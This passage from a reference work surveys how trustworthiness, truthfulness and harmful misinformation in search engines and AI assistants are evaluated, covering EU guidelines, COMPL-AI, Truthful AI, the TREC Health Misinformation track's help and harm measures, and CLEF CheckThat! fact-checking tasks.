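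The other tradition, in information retrieval, is about as old as the EU guidelines. *FACTS-IR* (Roegiest, Lipani and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop about fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety in the field. Bernard and Balog (2023) surveyed the research on most of these subjects in *A Systematic Review of Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics in Information Retrieval*. They found no standard definitions, and most of the work aimed to build either a fair system or a transparent one. Researchers often computed fairness automatically, but mostly relied on audits and user studies for accountability and transparency. Bernard and Balog therefore drew up a taxonomy of requirements for each notion and used it to propose practical definitions for measuring how far a system satisfies that notion. The reliance on audits and user studies suggests that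 test collections are well suited to only some of the EU requirements.

Most of these lists are weak evidence that the EU guidelines have shaped evaluation. Neither ELOQUENT's description of its 2026 lab nor Karlgren's slides mention the guidelines, and Karlgren and Talman's *ELOQUENT 2024 — Topical Quiz Task* says that the lab's criteria come from experience with deploying models in real tasks. Any link between those criteria and the guidelines is this reference's inference. The links drawn below to SWAN and to Bernard and Balog's review are also inferences, based on similar subject matter, not citations.

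### COMPL-AI and the requirements it could not test

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) does cite the 2019 guidelines, as the source of the principles in the AI Act's Recital 27. Starting from those principles, the team collected the Act's legal requirements under each one, restated them in technical terms and picked existing benchmarks to test them. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of 12 language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Those models are long out of date, but the gaps the team found in the tests are still instructive.

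The team derived no tests from two of the seven requirements. They interpreted human agency and oversight as a rule about how people deploy a system, with no technical consequences for the model inside it. They left out accountability because the recital names it without defining it.

Other requirements failed at a later step. For explainability, the team found no adequate tools, because a model's explanation of its own answer may not be reliable. Corrigibility, which in the Act concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition and no benchmark. For interpretability, the team settled for measuring calibration, which they admit covers only part of the idea.

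The privacy test checked whether a model had memorised certain personal details, such as a named person's email address. Without access to the training data, the team had to guess which details to look for, and every model got a perfect score. The team concluded that current tests could not detect the problem. A reader who saw only the scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was a much clearer case. The team wrote 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and counted how often the model denied being human. Everyone can agree on what a correct answer is, so this requirement is easy to take through all six steps.

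The team quoted the Act's rule on accuracy, but the tests they built from it measure robustness, such as whether a model still answers general-knowledge questions correctly when they contain spelling errors. They put their test of truthfulness, a benchmark called TruthfulQA, under transparency, together with tests of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. This placement is odd but legally defensible, because the Act requires developers to document what their models can do. However, the team averaged the scores, so a high score for programming could offset a low one for truthfulness. They also tested only the models themselves, so the results do not cover retrieval or citations.

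### A mapping for search engines and assistants

The table below gives each requirement a goal for information access and matches that goal with campaign tasks. The mapping is original to this reference, and neither the expert group nor the campaigns have endorsed it. "None" means no task covered here scores the goal, although other campaign tasks may.

| EU requirement | Goal for information access | Campaign task |
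|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can check what they read and make up their own minds | DRAGUN (TREC), on helping readers to assess news, in part |
| Technical robustness and safety | Answers are true, stay true when the question is reworded, and come with suitable confidence | Health Misinformation (TREC), R2C2 (NTCIR), ELOQUENT (CLEF) |
| Privacy and data governance | The system does not reveal personal information, and its sources are of good quality | None |
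| Transparency | Cited sources back the answer, and people know that a machine wrote it | RAG (TREC) for citations; none for disclosure |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Sources get a fair chance of being seen, and people get equally good answers in different languages | Fair Ranking (TREC), FairWeb (NTCIR), ELOQUENT (CLEF) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system limits the spread of false claims and uses little energy | CheckThat! (CLEF) for checking claims; none for energy |
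| Accountability | Outsiders can find out why an answer was wrong and have it corrected | None |

Truthfulness fits well under technical robustness, because the guidelines include accuracy in that requirement. Citation support fits less well under transparency, because a citation lets a reader trace a sentence to a page but does not show why the system chose that page.

Many tasks evaluate fairness, but they measure a particular kind. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which systems reordered abstracts of academic papers so that relevant authors from several groups were fairly represented. Participants did not know the groups when they submitted their runs, so they could not tune a system to favour particular ones. The task measures fairness to authors, not whether two people who ask the same question get equally good answers.

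CheckThat! is an indirect match too. The 2026 tasks CLEF lists for it include finding the scientific source behind a claim made online and checking claims that contain numbers. A system that does this well could help limit the spread of false claims, but the lab measures only how well systems check claims, not how their use affects society.

An evaluation campaign would struggle to measure accountability, because it depends on what a company does after someone complains. When Air Canada's chatbot misstated the bereavement fare, Jake Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to get redress. The runs submitted to TREC contain no record of how a company handles complaints, so assessors have nothing to grade. This fits Bernard and Balog's finding that researchers mostly study accountability through audits and user studies.

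### Trustworthiness depends on who is relying on what

A philosopher might object to measuring trustworthiness with a score for the system alone, because whether a system deserves reliance depends on who is using it and for what purpose. A doctor could reasonably use an assistant as a reminder about antibiotics even if a worried parent should not rely on it, because the doctor would probably notice a mistake.

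Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a related criticism of EU policy in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They argue that the AI Act simplistically equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that the EU is overselling what its regulation can do. They point to the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which described lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. The Act was meant to create trust, partly by requiring high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they go on sale. But a regulator's decision that a risk is acceptable does not give every individual a good reason to rely on the system, and it may not make them trust it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) had warned in a working paper that people's trust in AI could fail to match its trustworthiness.

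The Act's reliance on certification and risk management is defensible. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes them as proxies for trustworthiness, which let people depend on checks that others have made. Patients rely on regulators for the same reason, since almost nobody can test a medicine before taking it. But most search engines and assistants fall outside the high-risk category, so no one has to certify their accuracy and users lack this proxy.

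Scores are best reported with the conditions under which they were measured. For example, "This assistant answered 90 per cent of common health questions correctly, in English, in May" specifies the system, the task and the time. A doctor and a parent can draw different conclusions from it. The score doesn't determine how much error either of them should accept, so researchers shouldn't present a pass mark as if it came from the data.

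Some researchers wrongly measure only the person's side of the relation between a person and an AI system. Mehrotra and colleagues found that papers often confuse trust with trustworthiness, using rating scales or counting how often participants agree with the system.

### What readers can judge for themselves

The library scholar Patrick Wilson's 1983 book on "cognitive authority" describes how readers judge sources. Cognitive authority is the standing of people and texts whose word we accept on matters we cannot check. *Theorising notions of searching, (re)sources and evaluation* (Sundin, 2025) summarises Wilson's three tests: who wrote a text, where it was published, and whether its content is plausible given what the reader already knows. Sundin argues that AI-generated text has no author or publication history in the usual sense, which leaves only the test of plausibility.

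Plausibility is a poor test to be left with, because language models are very good at producing plausible text. It also works worst for the people who most need an answer. Sundin borrows an example from a 1961 book on retrieval, which contrasts pointing someone to an encyclopedia page with telling them the height of Mount Everest. In Sundin's version, the direct answer is 9,002 feet, which is about 20,000 feet too low but looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the height.

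Citations restore some of what is missing, since a reader can apply all three of Wilson's tests to a linked page. Sundin thinks many readers will not do this, because the summary looks authoritative enough. If so, evaluation results could partly replace the author's reputation. A reader who cannot identify an author could still learn how often the system has answered similar questions correctly, if someone publishes the results in a form ordinary people will see.

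### Truth can be disputed, and it can change

Writing an answer key requires knowing the answers, but medical advice changes and economists disagree about minimum wages. Whoever writes the key also gains some power over what assistants say. *Truthful AI* offers the most useful response among the works discussed here, because it proposes a standard that does not require judges to know everything.

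Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, begin by separating truthfulness from honesty. An honest system states only what it believes, while a truthful system states only what is true:

Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true

They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard because judges can check a statement against the facts without working out what, if anything, a language model believes. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood.

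No system can be right every time, so they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is negligent if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Telling someone to take antibiotics for a cold would count, because the evidence against it is easy to find. Repeating medical advice that everyone had good reason to accept at the time would not, even if a later trial overturned it. An evaluation campaign can handle much of the problem of changing facts in the same way, by dating its answer key and judging each answer against the evidence available on that date.

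For disputed questions, Evans and colleagues suggest judging how confidently the system speaks. An assistant that says without qualification that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would fail. It could pass by giving the same view tentatively and mentioning that many people disagree. They would even allow an assistant to say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. The risk is that assistants will add caveats to every sentence. Evans and colleagues expect users to avoid such products, which is plausible but depends on users noticing that a rival without caveats is less reliable.

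The danger of political capture is harder to answer. A government or company that controlled the judging could use it for censorship or propaganda. To reduce this risk, Evans and colleagues recommend that judges publish detailed reasons, mark many decisions as provisional and keep reviewing them, and that standards target only egregious falsehoods. The shared campaigns already have some protection, because they publish their judgements and other researchers can challenge them. They also tend to depend on questions with settled answers, which makes the scores easier to defend but less informative about politics, where capture would do the most damage.

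### One total can hide conflicts between goals

People choosing an assistant would like a single score, but COMPL-AI shows that one can hide differences between models. Guldimann and colleagues used simple averages because the AI Act does not rank its requirements. Two of the models they tested, Yi-34B and Llama 2-70B, both scored 0.75 overall. Yi-34B did better on technical robustness and safety (0.66 against 0.56) but worse on transparency (0.46 against 0.59). The overall score also included privacy scores, which were close to perfect for every model and so gave users almost no help in choosing between them.

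*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) tries to produce a less subjective overall assessment. It arranges the seven EU requirements and their components as a network, then applies PageRank, the algorithm that originally helped Google rank web pages by the links between them, and a related method called TrustRank. This is more systematic than a developer ticking boxes in ALTAI, but someone still has to make subjective choices before the calculation, about what belongs in the network and what connects to what.

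The goals can also conflict. Evans and colleagues point out that a system which never says anything fully meets their definition of truthfulness. Suppose a cautious assistant answers only 10 of 50 questions, all correctly, while a bolder one answers all 50 and gets 40 right. All of the cautious assistant's answers are true, compared with 80 per cent of the bolder one's, but it correctly answers only 20 per cent of the questions, compared with 80 per cent for the other. This resembles the trade-off between precision and recall, and is a good reason to measure relevance and truthfulness together.

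The result then depends heavily on the formula. For the cautious assistant, the simple average of 100 and 20 per cent is 60 per cent. The harmonic mean, which ALTAI's F1 score also uses, is only 33 per cent because it penalises a low value on either side. Sakai and colleagues used it to combine their scores for overconfidence and underconfidence, so that a system could not do well by sacrificing one for the other. Neither formula determines which assistant is better, though. Most people would probably prefer the cautious one for questions about drug doses and the bold one for pub quizzes.

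*ELOQUENT's Cultural Robustness and Diversity*, a 2026 task, has two conflicting goals. It rewards answers that vary when a system has to infer the user's culture from the language of the question, and answers that stay the same when the question names the culture. A single consistency score would penalise the variation that the organisers want, so they evaluate the two separately. Assistants that give health advice should be evaluated in the same way, because the drug names and the phone number should change between countries but the advice about antibiotics and colds should not.

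## Testing ranked search results for correct and harmful information

When judges grade only relevance, nDCG can give a ranking as much credit for a false blog post as for a true health service page, as the invented ranking of pages about antibiotics and colds showed. Keyword search has a similar weakness. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for the page's length. "Antibiotics cured my cold" and "Antibiotics do not cure colds" contain nearly the same words, so BM25 gives them similar scores.

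TREC ran a track on this problem for four years, as the Decision Track in 2019 and the Health Misinformation Track from 2020 to 2022. The 2019 guidelines distinguish three types of result: relevant and correct, incorrect, and non-relevant. Under these guidelines, systems should rank non-relevant pages above incorrect ones. For the question about colds, a page listing a pharmacy's opening hours should therefore rank above the blog post, because it is unhelpful but doesn't mislead the reader.

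### The 2019 track

Every topic was a question about whether a treatment works. The sample topic in the guidelines, "Can exercises treat scoliosis?", includes the reference number of a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research. Systems searched ClueWeb12-B13, a large set of web pages collected in 2012.

NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020) describes how assessors judged each page. They first graded it as not relevant, relevant or highly relevant. If it was relevant, they recorded whether it presented the treatment as effective, ineffective or inconclusive, or gave no information about effectiveness, and whether the page was credible. NIST then compared the page's claim with accepted medical opinion and counted a match as correct. This meant that an assessor with no medical training could report what a page claimed about scoliosis without knowing whether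 the claim was true. Assessors judged 50 of the 51 topics because the budget did not cover the last one.

A University of Waterloo team, which included some of the track's designers, tested whether favouring credible pages would move correct ones up the ranking. *UWaterlooMDS at the TREC 2019 Decision Track* (Abualsaud, Beylunioğlu and colleagues) describes a classifier that the team trained on 1,081 credible and 2,452 non-credible pages. In one run, they used it to give each page a bonus that could at most double its BM25 score.

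The table compares that run with plain BM25 on mean average precision (MAP). Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a relevant page appears, and MAP is the mean of average precision over all topics. The team computed MAP four times, each time changing which pages counted as relevant.

| Pages that count | BM25 | BM25 with credibility bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.376 | 0.345 |
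| Relevant and correct | 0.131 | 0.122 |
| Relevant and credible | 0.257 | 0.306 |
| Relevant, correct and credible | 0.096 | 0.119 |

Credibility, at least as this classifier measured it, was a weak guide to correctness. The bonus raised the score for credible pages by 19 per cent, but the score for correct pages fell by 7 per cent. Abualsaud and colleagues concluded that credibility did not seem to indicate correctness. However, a run that removed pages the classifier rated at least 95 per cent likely to be non-credible scored 7 per cent higher than BM25 on correctness in the top ten results, as measured by nDCG, though the difference was not statistically significant.

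In NIST's *Results* for 2019, only three runs have a higher MAP for relevance than Waterloo's plain BM25 baseline, and people had judged pages by hand to produce all three.

### Combining several aspects in one score

The organisers of the 2019 track wanted a single score for relevance, correctness and credibility. They took their measures from *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists* (Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen, 2017), which developed them for two aspects, relevance and credibility.

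One of the measures, normalised local rank error (NLRE), starts from two ideal rankings of the same pages, one by relevance alone and one by credibility alone. It then goes down the system's ranking one adjacent pair at a time. If the upper page of a pair belongs below the other in the ideal relevance ranking, the number of places between them is the relevance error, εᵣ. Otherwise the error is zero. The credibility error, ε꜀, works in the same way. For a list of *n* pages:

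LRE = Σ [(μ + εᵣ)(ν + ε꜀) − μν] ÷ log₂(1 + i), summed over the pairs i = 1 to n − 1

NLRE = 1 − LRE ÷ (a constant based on the worst possible ranking)

Suppose the ideal relevance order is A, B, C and the system returns C, A, B. In the first pair (C, A), C belongs third and A first, so the relevance error is 2. The second pair (A, B) is in the right order. With both weights set to 1 and no credibility errors, LRE is 2. If the first pair also has a credibility error of 1, its contribution rises to 3 × 2 − 1 = 5, so relevance and credibility errors in the same pair add more to LRE than they would separately.

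The weights μ and ν are meant to let researchers choose which aspect to emphasise. Lioma and colleagues write that a high μ emphasises relevance and a high ν emphasises credibility. But multiplying out the brackets gives νεᵣ + με꜀ + εᵣε꜀, in which μ multiplies the credibility error and ν the relevance error, so anyone who followed the description would have emphasised the wrong aspect.

NLRE was also poor at distinguishing the 2019 runs. All ten Waterloo runs scored between 0.996 and 0.999, probably because the worst possible ordering of a long list is so bad that real rankings look almost perfect by comparison. A more basic problem is that NLRE measures only the order of the pages. If every page in a list is equally irrelevant and equally unreliable, the list scores a perfect 1 because no page is out of order.

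*Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (Maistro, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) identifies this fault in earlier multi-aspect measures and proposes a method that avoids it and works for any number of aspects. In tests with up to five aspects on 425 runs from ten TREC tracks, the method distinguished between runs better than existing measures did. This is useful for comparing systems, but a measure that separates runs sharply can still rank them in an order that patients would disagree with.

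The other measure in the 2019 track, CAM, is a weighted average of the scores for the separate aspects. Plain BM25 ranked first among the Waterloo runs on CAM, with 0.548, but second from last when a page had to be relevant, correct and credible to count. An average lets high relevance make up for low correctness, even though the track existed because relevance does not make up for incorrect information for users.

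An average also needs weights. The data don't show which weights are right, and the choice can change which run scores higher. In the MAP figures above, if relevance, correctness and credibility have equal weight, the run with the credibility bonus leads plain BM25 by 0.258 to 0.255. If relevance has half the weight and the others a quarter each, plain BM25 leads by 0.285 to 0.280.

CLEF had faced a similar problem in eHealth, its lab on medical information. In the lab's search tasks for the general public, assessors graded pages for relevance and for how easily someone without medical training could understand them. In some years they also graded how trustworthy or credible a page seemed. Guido Zuccon, who later helped to organise the TREC track, devised a measure that multiplies a page's contribution for relevance by a value for its understandability, so a relevant page that few people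 can follow adds little to the score. Understandability is worth measuring because correct advice in specialist language may not help a patient. But false claims such as "antibiotics cure colds" can also be easy to understand, so understandability grades cannot replace a check on whether the advice is true.

### The 2020 and 2021 tracks

The 2020 track was about COVID-19, and systems searched news pages from January to April of that year. Besides ranking pages, teams could enter a task to find as much of the misinformation in the collection as possible.

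*University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) reports that some of the team's runs reordered the top 200 results by how likely each page was to contain misinformation, which moved harmful pages towards the end of the list. Reordering by credibility also reduced harm, and reduced it more with 200 results than with 100. The team had not found a good way to reduce harm and increase help at the same time, and suggested combining the two scores better.

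The 2021 track returned to general health, with 50 questions such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?" Half were about treatments that help and half about treatments that do not. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker describe the collection in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* as more than a billion English web pages from an April 2019 crawl, reduced to plain text. Assessors first graded each page for usefulness. If a page was useful, they recorded whether it supported the treatment, discouraged it or was neutral, then graded its credibility as low, good or excellent. They were told to ignore the organisers' answer while judging.

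The organisers then combined the three judgements into an order of preference:

| Preference | Does the page give the correct answer? | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 11 | Correct | Excellent |
| 10 or 9 | Correct | Good |
| 8 or 7 | Correct | Low or not judged |
| 6 or 5 | Neutral or not judged | Excellent |
| 4 or 3 | Neutral or not judged | Good |
| 2 or 1 | Neutral or not judged | Low or not judged |
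| 0 | Page is not useful | Not judged |
| −1 | Incorrect | Low or not judged |
| −2 | Incorrect | Good |
| −3 | Incorrect | Excellent |

Where a row has two values, a very useful page gets the higher one. Credibility raises the value of a correct page and lowers that of an incorrect one, since readers are more likely to believe a mistake on a hospital's website than on an anonymous blog. The organisers admit that some of the order is a matter of choice. For example, they favoured credibility over usefulness when they ranked a less useful page of excellent credibility (11) above a very useful one of good credibility (10).

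They also warn against using these numbers as grades in nDCG. The numbers only show which pages are better than others, so a page with a 12 is not twice as good as one with a 6.

### Compatibility

The organisers needed a measure that uses only the order, so they chose compatibility, which Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) develop in *Assessing top-k preferences*. Compatibility measures how similar a system's ranking is to the ranking an ideal system would return, without assigning a value to each page. If several pages are equally good, every order of them is ideal, and compatibility compares the system's ranking with the closest ideal one.

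The similarity comes from rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares two lists at every depth. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015), which used RBO to compare rankings of bloggers, gives this formula for lists *S* and *T* of length *N*:

RBO(S, T, p) = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × A(d), summed over d = 1 to N

A(d) = items that the top *d* of both lists have in common ÷ d

The parameter *p* lies between 0 and 1. A low value puts almost all the weight on the first few results, while a value near 1 gives more weight to results further down.

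The Health Misinformation Track computes compatibility twice, each time measuring how similar a system's ranking is to an ideal ranking. The first ideal ranking contains the pages with positive preference values, best first, and gives a "help" score. The second contains the pages with negative values, most harmful first, and gives a "harm" score. A good system has high help and low harm.

The five pages about colds show the difference from nDCG. Suppose the health service page has a preference value of 12, the history of penicillin is neutral and gets 3, the blog post gets −1, and the remaining two pages get 0. The helpful ideal is then the health service page followed by the history, and the harmful ideal contains only the blog post. With *p* at 0.8 and the blog post ranked first, the lists share one page at every depth:

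Harm = 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 × ½ + 0.64 × ⅓ + 0.512 × ¼ + 0.4096 × ⅕) = 0.365

With the blog post third, the first two terms disappear and harm falls to 0.085. The full results are:

| Ranking | nDCG@5 | Help | Harm | Help − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post first, health service page third | 0.91 | 0.127 | 0.365 | −0.238 |
| Health service page first, blog post third | 0.91 | 0.407 | 0.085 | 0.322 |

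The harm score of 0.365 is the highest possible here because the only harmful page comes first. Scores like these are useful for comparing rankings on the same topics, but they are not percentages of anything a user would recognise.

Subtracting harm from help raises the problem of weights again, because it treats one unit of harm as cancelling one unit of help. It also gives zero to a system that returns nothing, which ranks such a system above the 19 of 41 automatic runs that scored below zero in 2021. That ranking may be right for a question about a dangerous treatment. Reporting the two scores side by side is more informative. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), a paper by the University of Geneva's team, mentions a competing run with very little harm but a help score of only 0.006, because it had retrieved almost nothing helpful or harmful.

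### Vera and the results from 2021

Seven groups submitted 71 runs in 2021. The assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 topics, and the organisers dropped three of those for which nobody had found a harmful page, leaving 32.

| Run in 2021 | Help | Harm | Help − harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| T5 reranker (automatic) | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Geneva's combined ranking (automatic) | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
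| People searching for correct pages | 0.264 | 0.055 | 0.208 |
| T5 reranker with Vera, answer supplied | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |

The baseline's results resembled the harmful ideal slightly more than the helpful one. The best automatic run used T5, a Google language model, to reorder the BM25 results by relevance. It found more helpful pages but also slightly more harmful ones, as one would expect from a system that is better at recognising a page's subject. The Geneva team merged separate rankings for usefulness, supportiveness and credibility. Its results were less helpful but much less harmful. The two runs have almost identical difference scores, although a cautious patient might well prefer the Geneva run.

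The runs with Vera did far better than the rest. Pradeep, Ma, Nogueira and Lin published Vera in 2021 to reduce misinformation in health search. It reorders pages by their stance, ranking those that agree with a given answer above those that contradict it. For the track, the team rewrote each question by hand to fit the organisers' answer. BM25 then fetched pages for the rewritten question, T5 reordered them by relevance, and the team combined that order with Vera's. Help was about two and a half times the baseline's, and harm was almost three-quarters lower.

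The organisers suggest that the gain over T5 alone may come from promoting correct pages and demoting incorrect ones, but some of it seems to have come from the rewritten questions. Another run, which apparently used those questions with T5 but without Vera, scored 0.267 for help and 0.093 for harm. The rewritten questions would therefore account for about 60 per cent of the improvement in the difference score, and adding Vera for the rest.

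The Vera runs even beat a run in which people had searched for correct pages with the help of software. Clarke and colleagues call this impressive, but point out that the measure rewards sorting pages by credibility, which the people had not done. More importantly, the team gave its system the answers. A search engine with those answers could simply show the user whether ice helps a burn. The result therefore shows that software could separate pages by stance, but not whether it could determine which stance was correct.

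Other teams used the track's earlier judgements as training data. One Waterloo run in 2021 used a T5 model trained on the 2019 judgements to predict whether each page supported a treatment. A team from Santiago de Compostela trained a reliability classifier on past editions. This is a good use for an old test collection, but a model trained on one year's health questions may do worse on subjects the track never covered.

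### Predicting the answer in 2022

The final track tested the missing step by having systems answer 50 yes/no questions, half with the answer yes, and give each a score from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Clarke, Maistro and colleagues report the results in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

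| Prediction run in 2022 | Correct answers | Wrongly answered yes | Wrongly answered no | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo baseline | 28 of 50 | 17 | 5 | 0.557 |
| Best automatic run | 43 of 50 | 1 | 6 | 0.954 |
| Best manual run | 47 of 50 | 0 | 3 | 0.940 |

The best automatic run, gpt3b, appears to have used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its mistakes were mostly of a fairly safe kind, since it classified six effective treatments as ineffective and only one ineffective treatment as effective. How safe that is depends on the treatment, because missing an effective one can also harm a patient.

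The organisers also changed how assessors judged pages. Assessors recorded how useful each page was and what answer it gave, but no longer graded credibility separately. They then compared the very useful, correct pages side by side to pick out up to ten of the best. Comparing helps because many pages can share the top grade. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker describe an earlier TREC track in which 55 passages got the highest grade for the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", including one that mentioned iron only in a list of the nutrients in broccolini. People compare pages faster and more consistently than they grade them, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, so it makes sense to compare only the best candidates.

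Of the 45 judged topics, the organisers excluded eight that had no harmful pages. On the remaining 37, the two BM25 baselines scored 0.029 (short query) and 0.050 (full question) for help minus harm. The best run, which again combined Vera with a T5 reranker, scored 0.261, with help of 0.350 and harm of 0.089. The best run in 2021 had almost the same difference, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the topics and judging had changed. This time, however, the run was automatic and the organisers had kept the answers secret.

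Some of the same team's other runs show what happens when the predicted answer is wrong. Two prediction runs with "neg" in their names got 14 per cent of the questions right, while the runs they were named after got 86 per cent. These figures add up to 100, so the team had evidently reversed the answers. In the matching search runs, help fell from 0.341 to 0.148 and harm rose from 0.117 to 0.287, almost twice the harm of plain BM25. A system that ranks pages by its predicted answer will rank correct pages low whenever that prediction is wrong, whereas a plain keyword search leaves some disagreement in the results for a reader to notice.

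### What the answer keys leave out

The 2019 key allowed for inconclusive evidence, but the later keys for general health questions divided treatments into those that help and those that do not. Many patients ask about treatments backed only by weak or conflicting evidence. In the 2021 order of preference, even an excellent page that sets out both sides gets at most 6, while a page of low credibility that gives the official answer gets at least 7. This is reasonable for a question about ice on burns, but it would reward overconfidence on questions that researchers still dispute.

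Each answer in 2021 and 2022 also comes with a link to a single source. For "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", the source is the manufacturer of WD-40, which says no despite its commercial interest in finding new uses for the product. That seems good enough for this question, but a single page would be weak evidence for a harder one. The organisers attach a notice to every topic telling people not to base medical decisions on the answer.

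Medical evidence also changes. In 2020, the TREC Health Misinformation Track gave the example of early reports that ibuprofen might make COVID-19 worse. The organisers wanted later searches to avoid those articles or label them as potentially misleading, even though they may have been accurate accounts of the evidence at the time. A fixed test collection can show whether a system avoids outdated advice as long as its answer key is up to date. Once the key is outdated, systems will lose marks for returning correct advice that contradicts it.

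Credibility has a different weakness, because websites can imitate its signs. The Waterloo classifier of 2019 learned from every sequence of four characters in a page's code. Abualsaud and colleagues illustrate this with "HonCode", the name of a certification badge for health websites, and cite the code that displays the badge as an obvious phrase that helped them find similar pages. Any website can copy that code. Such a classifier may work well on pages whose authors know nothing about it, as in a test collection from 2012, but much less well once a supplement shop has a financial reason to fool it.

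The human judges had the opposite problem in 2021, because they saw only the plain text of each page, without its layout or pictures. The *TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track Assessing Guidelines* (2021) asked them to judge how credible each document was from that text. Fake badges could not influence them, but they also did not see the page as an ordinary reader would.

The harm score measures how prominently a system displays incorrect pages, regardless of how much the mistake could hurt a patient. A page that wrongly recommends ice for a burn counts as much as an equally credible page that wrongly tells someone to stop taking a heart drug. Grading medical severity would help, but the campaign would need doctors to assign the grades.

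## Testing whether systems can check claims

TREC's health track used questions whose answers the organisers already had, but checking a claim on social media requires finding evidence and deciding what it shows. CLEF's CheckThat! lab has tested systems on parts of this work every year since 2018. NTCIR ran a related task in 2014, and the results of a new one, on claims in scientific papers, came out in November 2026. Systems are now fairly good at finding the study a post refers to, but they still handle mixed evidence badly. The highest scores on scientific claims depended on a clue that a real fact-checker wouldn't have.

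### Truth as a classification problem

These tasks treat truthfulness as classification. A system receives a claim and some evidence, and returns one of a few verdicts, usually supported, refuted or undecided. The health service page from the earlier example refutes the claim "Antibiotics cure colds", the blog post supports it, and the pharmacy's opening hours leave it undecided. All three verdicts are correct, because the system judges the claim only against the evidence it receives.

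The usual measure is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict. This stops a system from doing well by always giving the most common verdict. If 80 of 100 claims are false and the rest are true, a system that calls everything false is right 80 per cent of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for the false claims but 0 for the true ones, so its macro F1 is 0.44.

### CheckThat! from 2018 to 2025

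Fact-checking journalists first decide which claims are worth checking. They look for earlier fact-checks, since false claims keep coming back in new wording, then gather more evidence, reach a verdict and write an article explaining it. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) arrange the lab's core tasks in this order. The lab added the article-writing task only in 2026.

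The CheckThat! lab began with political debates and speeches in English and Arabic. It added social media posts in 2020 and offered tasks in five languages in 2021 (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*). From 2023 it also covered supporting questions, such as whether a news article is politically biased. In 2025, 83 teams took part.

| Task in 2025 | Teams | Measure | Best score |
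|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence from a news article subjective or objective? | 21 | Macro F1 | 0.81 (English) |
| Rewrite a messy post as one clear claim | 18 | METEOR | 0.46 (English) |
| Is a claim involving numbers or dates true, false or conflicting? | 13 | Macro F1 | 0.60 (English) |
| Does a post contain a scientific claim, or mention a study or scientist? | 10 | Macro F1 | 0.80 |
| Which scientific paper does a post refer to? | 30 | MRR@5 | 0.68 |

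METEOR measures how closely the wording of a text matches a reference version. MRR@5 gives a system 1 point for ranking the right paper first, ½ for second, and so on down to ⅕ for fifth, with no points for lower places, and averages the points over all posts.

Only the numerical task required systems to judge whether claims were true, and its best English score was well below those of the other two classification tasks. The lab scored only the verdict, so a system that reached the right verdict by misreading a statistic got full marks. In 2026 the organisers tried to score the reasoning too.

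### Finding the study behind a post

People post things like "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work" without linking to the study. A fact-checker needs the study to judge how good it is and whether the post reports it accurately. In the first task of 2026, systems received posts in English, German and French and had to find the paper each post referred to among 10,000.

The winner among 37 teams scored 0.763 on MRR@5, averaged over the three languages. Its system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), translates German and French posts into English, retrieves 100 candidate papers and reorders them by similarity to the post. An LLM then reads the top ten and picks the paper that best supports the claim. The next two teams scored within 0.02 of the winner, according to the leaderboard in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026).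 The best score in 2025 was 0.68, but that task had fewer papers and only one language.

The winner's last step prompts the LLM to rule out papers that conflict with the post. This could exclude the correct paper when a post misreports a study, which is when a fact-checker most needs to trace the source.

### Ranking several lines of reasoning

*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) defines a numerical claim as one whose checking depends on a stated or implied quantity or date. For the 2026 task, the organisers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 20 reasoning traces (arguments that end in a verdict) for each training claim. They varied the model's randomness setting so that the arguments would differ.

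Teams then trained a second model, called a verifier, to rank the traces, and took their verdict from the top-ranked ones. They hoped that a model that often reasons badly would reason well in some attempts, and that the verifier could identify those attempts.

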